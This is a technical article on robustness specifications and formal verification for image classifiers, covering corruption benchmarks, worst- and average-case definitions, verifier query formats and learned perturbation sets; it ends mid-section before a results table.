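# Robustness specifications for neural networks and what they guarantee against unforeseen corruptions

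## Corruptions and what a robustness requirement says about them

A robustness specification states precisely which changes to an input a neural network must tolerate and what must stay the same when those changes occur. Engineers need such specifications because a network that does well on clean test data can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from that data, such as a street scene in light fog or a frame from a camera that moved. Machine learning researchers measure how often networks fail under such changes, and formal verification researchers try to prove that a network cannot fail under them, using methods developed for ordinary software. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

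For a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in total, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Here $x$ denotes this list and $y$ denotes the correct label. The network computes a list of scores $N(x)$, one per class, and its prediction $f(x)$ is the class with the highest score.

A *corruption* is a change to the input that should leave the right answer unchanged. It is a function $c(x, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the settings. A crude model of fog mixes every pixel with white:

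$$c(x, \theta) = (1-\theta)\,x + \theta$$

At $\theta = 0.3$, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.3 and a white pixel stays at 1. The type of corruption (fog) determines the function, and the *severity* is the position of $\theta$ on its scale. More realistic fog needs more settings, such as a density and a random cloud pattern, and $\theta$ then includes all of them. Near $\theta = 1$, the picture is a white rectangle with no right answer left to preserve, so the change no longer counts as a corruption.

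An *adversarial perturbation* is also a small change that leaves the right answer the same, but somebody has chosen it to make the classifier wrong, usually by computing which pixel changes do the most damage to that particular network. Fog, by contrast, does not depend on the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured corruptions by average performance and treated adversarial robustness as worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier. But an engineer can also measure worst-case performance on changes that nobody tailored, such as the worst fog density in a range.

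### ImageNet-C

The same 2019 paper introduced ImageNet-C and a companion set, together the first comprehensive benchmark of this kind to its authors' knowledge. ImageNet-C contains 75 versions of the ImageNet validation images, which cover 1,000 classes of object. Each version applies one of 15 programmed corruptions at one of five severities.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
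| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Where possible, the corruptions also vary within a severity level. For example, each foggy image has its own fog cloud. Researchers were meant to train on clean images and use the 15 corruptions only for testing.

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is a classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

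$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. An mCE of 76.7%, the score of the then common network ResNet-50, is therefore not an error rate. It means that ResNet-50's errors under corruption came, on average over the 15 types, to 76.7% of AlexNet's.

Most of that gain came from better accuracy in general, not from robustness. On clean images, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before taking the ratio, ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, meaning that it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. Some larger networks of the time did better on both scores. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%. These results are old, but a fall in mCE or any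 similar score can still come from better accuracy in general.

### Specifications

ImageNet-C produces a score, and a score has no pass mark. A specification does have one. In the usual definition, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) states in compact form, a *specification* is a pair $(\Phi, \Psi)$. The input condition $\Phi$ picks out some inputs, and the output condition $\Psi$ has to hold for the network's output on every one of them:

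$$\text{for all } x':\quad \Phi(x') \Rightarrow \Psi(N(x'))$$

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) uses the standard term *counterexample* for an input that meets the specification's input condition but whose output violates the output condition. One counterexample refutes the specification.

For robustness, the input condition is membership in a *perturbation set*, the set of all changed versions of $x$ that the requirement covers:

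$$S(x) = \{\, c(x,\theta) : \theta \in \Theta \,\}$$

If the requirement covers fog up to density 0.3, then $\Theta$ is the interval from 0 to 0.3, and $S(x)$ is a continuous family of increasingly pale pictures, starting with $x$. If it covers several types of corruption, $S(x)$ is the union of the sets for each type. Much of the verification literature instead uses a *norm ball*, the set of all inputs within a fixed pixel-by-pixel distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

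A robustness specification requires that an answer not change but leaves out what makes the answer right, because nobody can write down a formula for "this picture shows a pedestrian". *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for writing and checking specifications, gives this as a reason why verification research has stayed so close to robustness, which has a clear definition even where a full description of correct behaviour is impractical or impossible.

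Every robustness requirement specifies the images it starts from, the corruptions and severities it covers, what the output must preserve, and how often it must do so.

A robustness requirement would ideally apply to every image the system will ever process. But that set usually has no precise mathematical definition, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, so the common approach is to take a data set and require robustness in a small region around each member. The guarantee covers only those regions, so its relevance to future images depends on how close they are to the images in the data set.

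*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) separates two limits that are easy to confuse. The first defines which inputs are admissible, for instance by requiring every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1. The second defines how far the changed input may lie from the original, under a chosen distance measure. A requirement can also list severity levels, as ImageNet-C does, or cover a whole range. These are different requirements, because a classifier that is right at fog densities 0.1 and 0.2 may still be wrong at 0.15.

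What must be preserved has at least four common answers:

- The correct label: $f(x') = y$ for the changed image $x'$.
- The same prediction: $f(x') = f(x)$, right or wrong. A classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit in every weather meets this condition perfectly.
- Confidence: the network must keep its answer and also remain sure of it.
- A bounded change of output: $\lVert N(x') - N(x) \rVert \le \delta$, so that the scores may move by no more than a fixed amount.

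The second of these doesn't require knowing the label, which makes it convenient for measuring stability. Hendrycks and Dietterich used it for their companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences of slightly changing images. Their ResNet-18 network changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when only the scale of the picture varied.

These conditions cannot all be ranked by strength. Suppose each score may move by at most 0.1. If the top class leads the runner-up by 0.15, one can fall and the other rise enough to flip the prediction. If it leads by more than 0.2, twice the permitted movement, the prediction cannot flip. Bounding the change in output therefore protects the label only where the lead is large enough. Conversely, a network can keep its label everywhere even if its scores vary widely. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*,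 Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) found many such notions in use, some only implicit in a training method, with subtle connections between them, so a claim that a network is robust means little unless it specifies which notion it uses.

### Always, on average, or up to a tolerated failure rate

How often the condition must hold makes the largest difference to the numbers. *Worst-case robustness* means that the answer is right for every member of the perturbation set. For one image it is either 1 or 0:

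$$R_{\text{worst}}(x,y) = \min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. *Average-case robustness* is the share of right answers when the settings come at random from some distribution $\omega$:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(x,y) = \Pr_{\theta \sim \omega}\big[f(c(x,\theta)) = y\big]$$

A tolerance-based requirement turns this share back into a yes-or-no condition by capping the failures at a rate $\kappa$:

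$$\Pr_{\theta \sim \omega}\big[f(c(x,\theta)) \neq y\big] \le \kappa$$

Averaging any of the three over a set of test images gives a figure for the whole classifier. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the first two definitions for norm balls and proves that the worst-case figure never exceeds the average-case one. This holds because an image that scores 1 in the worst case is classified correctly at every setting, so its average is also 1, and an image that scores 0 cannot have a lower average.

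Average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and the share of images that meet a per-image requirement can differ widely. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 images under 20 equally likely fog settings and gets each image wrong on exactly one setting. It makes 1,000 errors in 20,000 classifications, so its average accuracy is 95%. Its worst-case accuracy is 0%, because it gets no image right on all 20 settings. Each image fails on 5% of the settings, so a per-image requirement holds for all 1,000 images if its tolerance is 5% and for none if its tolerance is 4%.

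The 1,000 errors could also be distributed differently. In the table below, the first two rows both fit the example, and the third shows another classifier with the same average.

| How the 1,000 errors fall | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Images within 5% tolerance | Accuracy at the worst single setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per image, spread evenly over the settings | 95% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
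| One per image, always in the thickest fog | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 20 settings for 50 images, none for the other 950 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

An operator would want to know which of these classifiers a vehicle was using. The second is useless in thick fog and perfect otherwise, so a fog sensor would solve the problem. The third misclassifies the same 50 pictures in every fog setting, which may have little to do with fog. The last column also matters for reading formulas. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote adversarial robustness with the minimum outside the average over images, which taken literally means applying the same change to every image. Wang and colleagues put the minimum inside, so each image gets its own worst change. In the first row of the table, Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula gives 95% and Wang and colleagues' gives 0%.

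The average also depends on the distribution $\omega$, which was uniform over the 20 settings in the example. If the thickest fog occurs on one foggy day in a thousand, the classifier in the second row has an average accuracy of 99.9%. On a mountain pass, where the thickest fog is more common, its average may be 60%. Wang and colleagues note that the distribution is rarely known in practice and that the Gaussian and uniform distributions common in the literature are only illustrations. Much of the appeal of the worst-case figure is that it does not depend on the distribution.

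The gap also appears in practice. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that training on random perturbations raises average-case robustness but leaves worst-case robustness near zero. People disagree about how much this matters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for a tolerance, requiring robustness to most perturbations, because training against the worst case is overly conservative and training for the average leaves the network brittle. A tolerance seems reasonable for weather and sensor noise, provided that $\kappa$ reflects how much harm a failure would do. The argument is much weaker against an attacker, who will look for perturbations in the remaining 5%.

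A tolerance also has a practical drawback. Anyone can count the failures across 20 settings, but the failure rate over a continuous range can only be estimated from samples. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that no finite number of samples verifies the condition outright. Sampling gives only a probability that the failure probability is below $\kappa$, which is harder to explain to a regulator than a count.

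### Local and global requirements

All the requirements so far are *local*, meaning that each concerns the inputs near a given reference input. Given a reference image $x$ and its label, running the network once on a changed image $x'$ shows whether $x'$ is a counterexample. However, local requirements cover the input space only sparsely, and Boetius and Leue stress that a network in use will very likely receive inputs that are not close to any of the reference images.

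A *global* requirement covers all inputs. The most obvious one, that any two inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of each other get the same class, can be met only by a classifier that gives every input the same class. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 per pixel. Since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a chain of 100 steps no larger than $\varepsilon$ can lead from any image to any other, such as from a cat to a lorry. Each step must preserve the class, so the cat and the lorry must get the same class, as must every other image.

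Boetius and Leue describe two solutions to this problem. One limits how much the scores may change instead of requiring the same class. The other gives the network an extra output that means "not robust here", which it may use for inputs near the border between classes. A third option is to require robustness only for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) presented the first automated technique for verifying global robustness in this form.

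Global requirements are harder to check, partly because a counterexample is now a pair of inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes them as *hyperproperties*, properties that relate several runs of the same network, and notes that most existing work verifies local robustness. Wang and colleagues use "global robustness" for the average of local results over the data distribution, which still contains only local information. Below, "global" always means over all inputs.

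### Testing and proving

A test runs the network on some members of the perturbation set and checks the answers. One wrong answer proves that the network fails a worst-case requirement, but if every answer is right, the test shows only that the network is correct on the members tried. With 20 fog settings, 20 runs per image cover the whole set, and a complete test of a finite set amounts to a proof. If the set includes every density between 0 and 0.3, no number of runs can cover it in practice. ImageNet-C, with its five levels and one random cloud per image, is a test in this sense.

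A proof covers the whole set at once by reasoning about the network's arithmetic. A *verifier* is a program that attempts such a proof, and its result when it succeeds on a given input is a *certificate*. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. According to Boetius and Leue, a verifier should ideally be sound, meaning that it reports a specification as satisfied only when it is, and complete, meaning that it always finishes with an answer. In practice, verifiers often run out of time, and an image without a certificate may still be robust. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a search finds no failure is an upper bound.

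### Writing a requirement for a verifier

The standard format for such requirements is VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the original design, in which one file contains the network in the ONNX exchange format and another contains the conditions in a notation borrowed from SMT-LIB, the common language of automated logic solvers. The paper's example is a network for adaptive cruise control with three inputs: the car's own speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, and the distance between the two. The input condition sets a lower and an upper bound for each, and the output condition limits the suggested acceleration to a fixed range.

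A robustness requirement looks much the same. Here is one for a toy image with two pixels, whose values are 0.40 and 0.70. There are three classes, and class 0 is correct. Each pixel's value may change by up to 0.05.

```
; the allowed inputs
(assert (and (<= 0.35 X_0) (<= X_0 0.45)))
(assert (and (<= 0.65 X_1) (<= X_1 0.75)))

; some wrong class scores at least as high as class 0
(assert (or (<= Y_0 Y_1) (<= Y_0 Y_2)))
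```

The last line describes the failure rather than the requirement, because a verifier searches for values that make all the assertions true together, so the file has to define a counterexample. If such values exist, the query is *satisfiable* and the network is not robust around this image. If the verifier shows that none exist, the query is *unsatisfiable* and the requirement holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out this convention in the rules of the field's annual contest, where robustness likewise appears as the condition that any other class wins.

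Users have to negate the requirement themselves, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among the weaknesses of the format. Another weakness is length. The first version of VNN-LIB has no way to say "every pixel", so one line of mathematics becomes a couple of thousand lines of text for a small image. Higher-level languages do this work for the user. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for one such language, Vehicle, defines a valid image, an allowed change and a correct answer in a few lines each, and then requires robustness around every image in a data set of handwritten digits. Vehicle compiles this into queries for a verifier. The tutorial's run has nine queries per image, the same as the number of wrong digits. Vehicle also reports a separate verdict for each image, because a single verdict on the whole data set would almost always be "not robust".

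A second version of the standard is now replacing the first. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced it in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lays out its foundations. The first version had no formal grammar, and different verifiers came to accept incompatible dialects of it. Version 2.0 has a grammar and a fixed meaning for every query. Two additions bear directly on robustness. First, a query can declare the same network twice, with the keyword `equal-to`, and so compare its outputs on two different inputs, which a global requirement needs. Second, a query must declare its number type. Networks run on rounded floating-point numbers, while many verifiers treat the arithmetic as exact. Declaring the type `real` explicitly permits this and accepts that the result may be unsound. In the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and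 colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track came with a version in the new format, although tools still fell back on the old one when a query used constructs they did not support.

### Requirements about confidence

The toy query treats all wrong answers alike. A network that calls a horse a deer with 24% confidence fails it just as badly as one that does so with 99%. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed a small grammar for output conditions that can tell the two apart. Its building blocks are linear inequalities between the scores and limits on confidence, and "and" and "or" combine them freely. Confidence here is the softmax of the scores as a percentage. For scores $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the confidence in class $t$ is

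$$\text{Conf}_t = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{z_i}}$$

Several notions of robustness then become instances of one scheme.

| Variant | What must hold for every $x'$ in $S(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Standard | The prediction is the same as for $x$ |
| Relaxed | The prediction is the same, or the network's confidence in its new prediction is below a threshold $\tau$ |
| Strong | If confidence at $x$ was at least $\tau_1$, the prediction is the same and confidence in it stays above $\tau_2$ |
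| Smooth | Confidence in the original class changes by less than $\tau$ |
| Top-$k$ | The $k$ highest-scoring classes are the same set as for $x$ |

Different definitions of robustness can give different results for the same perturbation. In one example, a network classified an image as a horse with 85.64% confidence and a perturbed version as a deer with 24.13% confidence. This violates standard robustness, but relaxed robustness with an 80% threshold holds because every misclassification in the set had confidence below that threshold. In another example, the network still classified a ship correctly after perturbation, but its confidence fell from 96.17% to 22.21%. This satisfies standard robustness but violates strong robustness with a 30% confidence floor. A handwritten 7 misclassified as a 9 still satisfied top-2 robustness, because 7 and 9 were the two leading classes before and after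 the perturbation.

The relaxed version is a sensible requirement if the surrounding system discards low-confidence answers or passes them to a person. It is not sensible if the system acts on whichever class scores highest, because the deer answer is then a mistake.

Verifiers mostly handle linear conditions, and softmax is not linear, so Afzal and colleagues replaced each limit on confidence with a limit on the lead of the top class over the runner-up. If class $t$ leads by less than

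$$\delta = -\ln\left(\frac{100}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

then its confidence is certainly below $\tau$. For $\tau = 80$ this gives $\delta = \ln 4$, about 1.39. The converse does not hold. With ten classes, the top class can lead all nine others by exactly 1.39 and have a confidence of only $100/(1 + 9/4)$, or about 31%. So a proof of the linear condition is also a proof of the original, but a reported counterexample may be a much less confident mistake than the 80% threshold suggests.

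Most verifiers are also built for output conditions joined entirely by "and" or entirely by "or", but several variants in the grammar mix the two. The paper proposes appending a few layers to the network to compute the condition, so that the verifier only has to compare a single number with a threshold. On 8,870 benchmarks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters, this did better than writing the conditions directly into a solver that accepts them.

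The grammar varies only the output condition of the specification. Every variant has the same input condition, that $x'$ lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and this condition also has to change for fog or blur.

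## How a set of corruptions is written down

The input condition for fog or blur must give the verifier an exact rule for which pictures the corruption could produce from $x$. The rule can be a norm ball or a formula with a range for each setting, like the one for fog above. When nobody can write a formula, researchers train a neural network on pairs of clean and corrupted pictures and use the set of pictures it can produce from $x$.

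### What a norm ball contains

Two measures of distance dominate. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single value, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a change $\Delta = x' - x$,

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\Delta_i|, \qquad \lVert \Delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$$

A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification data set, is 32 by 32 pixels and has 3,072 values. Adding 0.1 to every value makes the image slightly brighter. The L∞ size of this change is 0.1, but its L2 size is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54.

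An L2 ball of radius 5.54 therefore contains the brighter picture, along with a vast number of pictures unrelated to brightness. It contains every picture made by turning any ten black pixels white, because that changes 30 values by 1 each and $\sqrt{30}$ is about 5.48. If the values in the original have a standard deviation below 0.1, as in a dim, flat scene, the ball also contains a uniform grey square.

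The L∞ ball of radius 0.1 fits better, but it still lets each value move independently. It contains $2^{3072}$ pictures in which every value has moved by exactly 0.1, up or down, and only two of them are a uniform brightening and a uniform darkening. All the brightness shifts up to 0.1 form a single line segment in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A proof for the whole ball covers that segment, but a counterexample in the ball is almost certain to be speckle, from which the engineer learns nothing about brightness.

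A smaller ball can leave out corruptions it was meant to cover. For CIFAR-10, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses an L∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, which is a common choice. The brightness shift of 0.1 lies well outside that ball. Camera movement can require a much larger one. If a picture shows black and white stripes one pixel wide and the camera moves by one pixel, every value changes by 1. The smallest L∞ ball around the original picture that contains the moved one therefore has radius 1, and it contains every possible image.

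Comparisons between corruptions need care because one set can contain another. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used a verifier to test an aviation network against noise, brightness, contrast and some combinations, and found it considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast changes. Some of that gap is expected. If noise of size $\varepsilon$ may move each value independently, the noise set contains all brightness shifts up to $\varepsilon$, so any network robust to the noise is also robust to brightness shifts up to that size.

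Norm balls are still a reasonable choice for sensor noise, which disturbs pixels separately, and for an attacker who can alter any pixel. They fit other changes poorly, as verification researchers recognised early. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) defined robustness through affine transformations, such as rotation and scaling, and photometric ones, such as brightness and contrast, and showed that earlier notions of robustness could not express this definition.

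### Formulas with a few settings

A formula describes a corruption with one or two settings instead of thousands of independent pixel changes. The table lists common formulas, each for a single corruption. Positions $(i, j)$ are relative to the centre of the picture.

| Corruption | Changed picture | Free settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $x + b$ | 1: the shift $b$ |
| Contrast | $a\,x$ | 1: the factor $a$ |
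| Rotation | the value at $(i,j)$ comes from position $(i\cos\alpha + j\sin\alpha,\; -i\sin\alpha + j\cos\alpha)$ in $x$ | 1: the angle $\alpha$ |
| Gaussian blur | each value becomes a weighted average of its neighbours; a neighbour $u$ columns and $v$ rows away has a weight proportional to $e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2\sigma^2}$ | 1: the width $\sigma$ |
| Motion blur | each value becomes the average along a line of length $\ell$ at angle $\varphi$ | 2: $\ell$ and $\varphi$ |

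The formulas for brightness, contrast and rotation follow *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023). Values above 1 or below 0 need clipping. Multiplying by $a$ changes the brightness as well as the contrast, so other definitions stretch the values around the picture's average instead. A claim such as "robust to contrast changes of 20%" therefore needs to specify the formula.

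Rotation also requires a choice of interpolation method, because rotated pixels usually don't line up with the original grid. At an angle of 30°, the new pixel at (10, 0) takes its value from position (8.66, −5) in the old picture, which lies between pixels. Linear interpolation mixes the two nearest pixels, taking 34% of the value at (8, −5) and 66% of the value at (9, −5). As the angle grows, the source position moves along a curve and the mixture keeps changing, so the pixel values are not a linear function of the angle. Yuan and colleagues give this as the reason earlier methods had to enclose the rotated pictures in a larger, simpler set. Brightness and contrast are easier because every value changes in proportion to the setting.

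The general affine transformation has six settings, four in a 2 by 2 matrix and two for a shift, and covers rotation, scaling, skewing and translation together. Formulas can also be combined. For example, blurring a picture and then brightening it takes two settings, $\sigma$ and $b$. Each extra setting adds a dimension to the set, but six dimensions is still far fewer than 3,072.

The sets also have the advantage of being nested. A network that is robust to every brightness shift up to 0.2 is also robust to every shift up to 0.1, so a network that fails at 0.1 is not robust up to 0.2 either. Elboher and colleagues used this nesting and reused earlier results to cut the number of runs of their verifier by nearly 60%.

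Most usefully, the settings correspond to physical quantities. An engineer can compare "rotation up to 3°" with the tolerance of the bracket that holds the camera, but can't do the same with an L2 radius of 5.54.

The formula is still a model of what happens to the stored numbers, and the physical process happens earlier, in the air, the lens and the sensor. The fog formula in the previous section whitens every pixel equally. In real fog, light fades with distance, and the usual model is

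$$x'_i = e^{-\beta d_i}\,x_i + (1 - e^{-\beta d_i})\,A$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to whatever pixel $i$ shows, $\beta$ is the density of the fog and $A$ is its brightness. With $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, a kerb 10 metres away keeps 74% of its original signal and a lorry 100 metres away keeps 5%. A network could pass a test with uniform fog of any moderate density and still miss that lorry. The better formula has only two settings, but it also needs the distances, which an ordinary photograph does not record.

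Other formulas have similar gaps. Darkening an overexposed sky turns it flat grey, but a shorter exposure would have shown the clouds. Rotating a stored picture leaves empty corners where a tilted camera would have recorded more of the scene. Out-of-focus blur depends on distance, and motion blur differs between a parked car and a moving one. Proving that a network meets a requirement for such a formula does not guarantee that the formula covers the corruptions a real lens or real weather will produce.

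### Sets learned from examples

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, dispensed with the formula. Their method needs only pairs of pictures $(x, \tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is a corrupted version of $x$. From these pairs it trains a generator $g$, a network that takes a picture and a list of numbers $z$, called a *latent code*, and outputs a changed picture. The perturbation set is what the generator produces from all codes up to a certain length:

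$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \lVert z \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

This is also a norm ball, but it contains latent codes rather than images. The generator maps these codes to foggy, blurred or pixelated versions of $x$.

Wong and Kolter used a type of generator called a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks. The encoder takes the clean and corrupted pictures and outputs a normal distribution over codes that could describe the change. The generator takes the clean picture and a code from this distribution and is trained to rebuild the corrupted picture. The *prior* takes only the clean picture and outputs its own distribution over codes. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt picture and differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior's. The encoder is not needed after training, because the prior gives a distribution of plausible codes for a new picture.

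The length of a code is its distance from the centre of the prior, measured in the prior's standard deviations. A code of length zero therefore produces a typical corrupted picture, which is not necessarily the untouched original. So $\varepsilon$ measures how unusual a change is compared with the training pairs, not how severe it is.

A learned set can be wrong, so Wong and Kolter defined two properties that relate it to a real pair $(x, \tilde{x})$. The *necessary subset* property holds with error $\delta$ if some member of $S(x)$ lies within distance $\delta$ of $\tilde{x}$. Worst-case requirements need this property because a set that misses real corruptions would make them too easy to prove. The *sufficient likelihood* property holds at level $\delta$ if the probability density the model assigns to the real picture $\tilde{x}$, averaged over random codes, is at least $\delta$. This property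 matters for average-case robustness and for training on random samples from the set.

Their first theorem links the necessary subset property to the training objective. Suppose that codes drawn from the encoder's distribution rebuild $\tilde{x}$ with an expected squared error of at most $D$. Then there is a code of length at most $\varepsilon$ whose picture has a squared error of at most $\delta$, where

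$$\varepsilon = B\,r + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}, \qquad \delta = \frac{D}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $r$ is the radius of a ball that contains a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the probability in a standard normal distribution. Each $K_i$ bounds the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior in the $i$-th coordinate of the code, and $B$ is a constant that approaches 1 as the $K_i$ shrink.

If the average error over all the encoder's codes is $D$, the codes inside the ball cannot all have errors above $D/(1-\alpha)$, because those codes alone would then push the average above $D$. So at least one code near the centre of the encoder's distribution has an error of at most $D/(1-\alpha)$. That centre is close to the prior's if the $K_i$ are small, and the triangle inequality then bounds the distance from the code to the prior's centre. A larger ball gives a lower bound on the error. For a code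 of two numbers, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $r = 1.18$ and an error of up to $2D$, while $\alpha = 0.05$ gives $r = 2.45$ and an error of up to $1.05D$.

The theorem bounds how far the real corruption can be from the nearest member of the set, but not from the other members. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a spike. As the spike becomes taller and narrower, the function's average goes to zero and its maximum to infinity, so a generator with a tiny average error can still produce an absurd picture for some codes. In their set for CIFAR-10, the error was 0.005 for the nearest member, 0.029 on average and 0.17 for the farthest member a search found. A large error for the farthest member isn't necessarily a fault, since a set that covers both fog and blur has to contain pictures that look unlike each other, but this error can't be used to tell useful variety from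 nonsense.

They also set the full radius large enough to contain the centre of the encoder's distribution for every pair in a validation set, reasoning that too large a set is usually better than one that leaves out real changes.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used 12 of the 15 corruptions in the small-image version of ImageNet-C, all at severity 5, which gave 600,000 corrupted training images. They omitted the three kinds of noise as too similar to the noise that norm balls already describe. Three more corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) were held out for testing. The full radius of the learned set was 28.

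They then trained classifiers in several ways. The right-hand column of the table gives worst-case accuracy at a radius of 3.9, which is the median length of the codes for real corrupted pictures.

| Training | Clean | 12 corruptions | 3 held-out corruptions | Worst case, $\varepsilon = 3.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| The corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% |
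| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial training on an L2 ball | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial training on an L∞ ball | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% |

Compared with training on the corrupted pictures, adversarial training on the learned set raised accuracy on the held-out corruptions from 85.0% to 89.9% and worst-case accuracy from 37.2% to 66.1%. (The running text of the paper compares 66% with 17.8%, but for training on the corrupted pictures 17.8% is the result at a radius of 10.2.)

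Training on random samples accounts for most of the gain. Searching for the worst member of the set added 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on the held-out corruptions and 2.8 points to worst-case accuracy at radius 3.9. At radius 10.2, it raised worst-case accuracy from 43.4% to 55.6%. The generator's samples probably made better training material than the corrupted pictures because they were more varied. The pictures were all at the highest severity, whereas the generator also produces blends of different corruptions.

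The worst-case column favours the classifiers trained on the learned set, because it measures accuracy on the worst corruptions found in that same set. Wong and Kolter call the norm-ball classifiers' lower scores unsurprising for this reason. An optimiser found these corruptions and may have missed worse ones, so the true worst-case accuracies may be lower. The held-out column is fairer, though Gaussian blur is not very different from the four other blurs used in training.

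The radius is also difficult to interpret. Each type of corruption had its own range of code lengths. A radius of 5 covered all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but left out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. The 66.1% at radius 3.9 therefore applies to only some corruptions and does not cover fog. An engineer could not specify "fog up to density 0.3" by choosing $\varepsilon$.

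Wong and Kolter also obtained certificates by applying randomized smoothing to the codes, so that the classifier took a majority vote over randomly generated corruptions of its input. Their most robust version had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at radius 3.9 and 0% at radius 10.2. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell to 86.7%.

Wong and Kolter point out that an exact set will always be better than a learned approximation, so learning a set makes sense only where no exact formula exists. They tried the method on rotated and rescaled handwritten digits only to check it. In that test, a set learned from one changed version of each digit was about as accurate as one learned from an unlimited supply.

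Changes in lighting are a more natural use of a learned set. One experiment used a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, to train networks to label the material at each pixel. At the largest radius, adversarial training on the learned lighting changes gave a worst-case accuracy of 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for training on the photographs themselves. On ordinary test photographs, however, it gave a lower accuracy, 41.7% compared with 45.2%. At that radius, the generated pictures had also begun to contain dark shadows that hid the objects.

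### Putting the generator inside the specification

An optimiser can search a learned set, but a proof has to cover all of it. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, did this by making the generator part of the network under verification. Their motivating example was a street sign under varying amounts of snow, for which nobody has a simple expression. The requirement is that every picture in the learned set gets the correct label $y$. Since each of those pictures comes from a code, they rewrote it as a condition on codes:

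$$\text{for all } z:\quad \lVert z \rVert \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(g(z, x)) = y$$

The generator's output feeds into the classifier, so the two form one larger network whose input is $z$. The input condition is again a norm ball, which existing verifiers accept, but Wu and colleagues had to extend those verifiers to handle the curved functions in the last layer of most image generators.

They trained a separate generator for each corruption and tried to verify a small classifier on the first 100 test images that it classified correctly. For CIFAR-10, these are the numbers of images they could certify within 20 minutes each:

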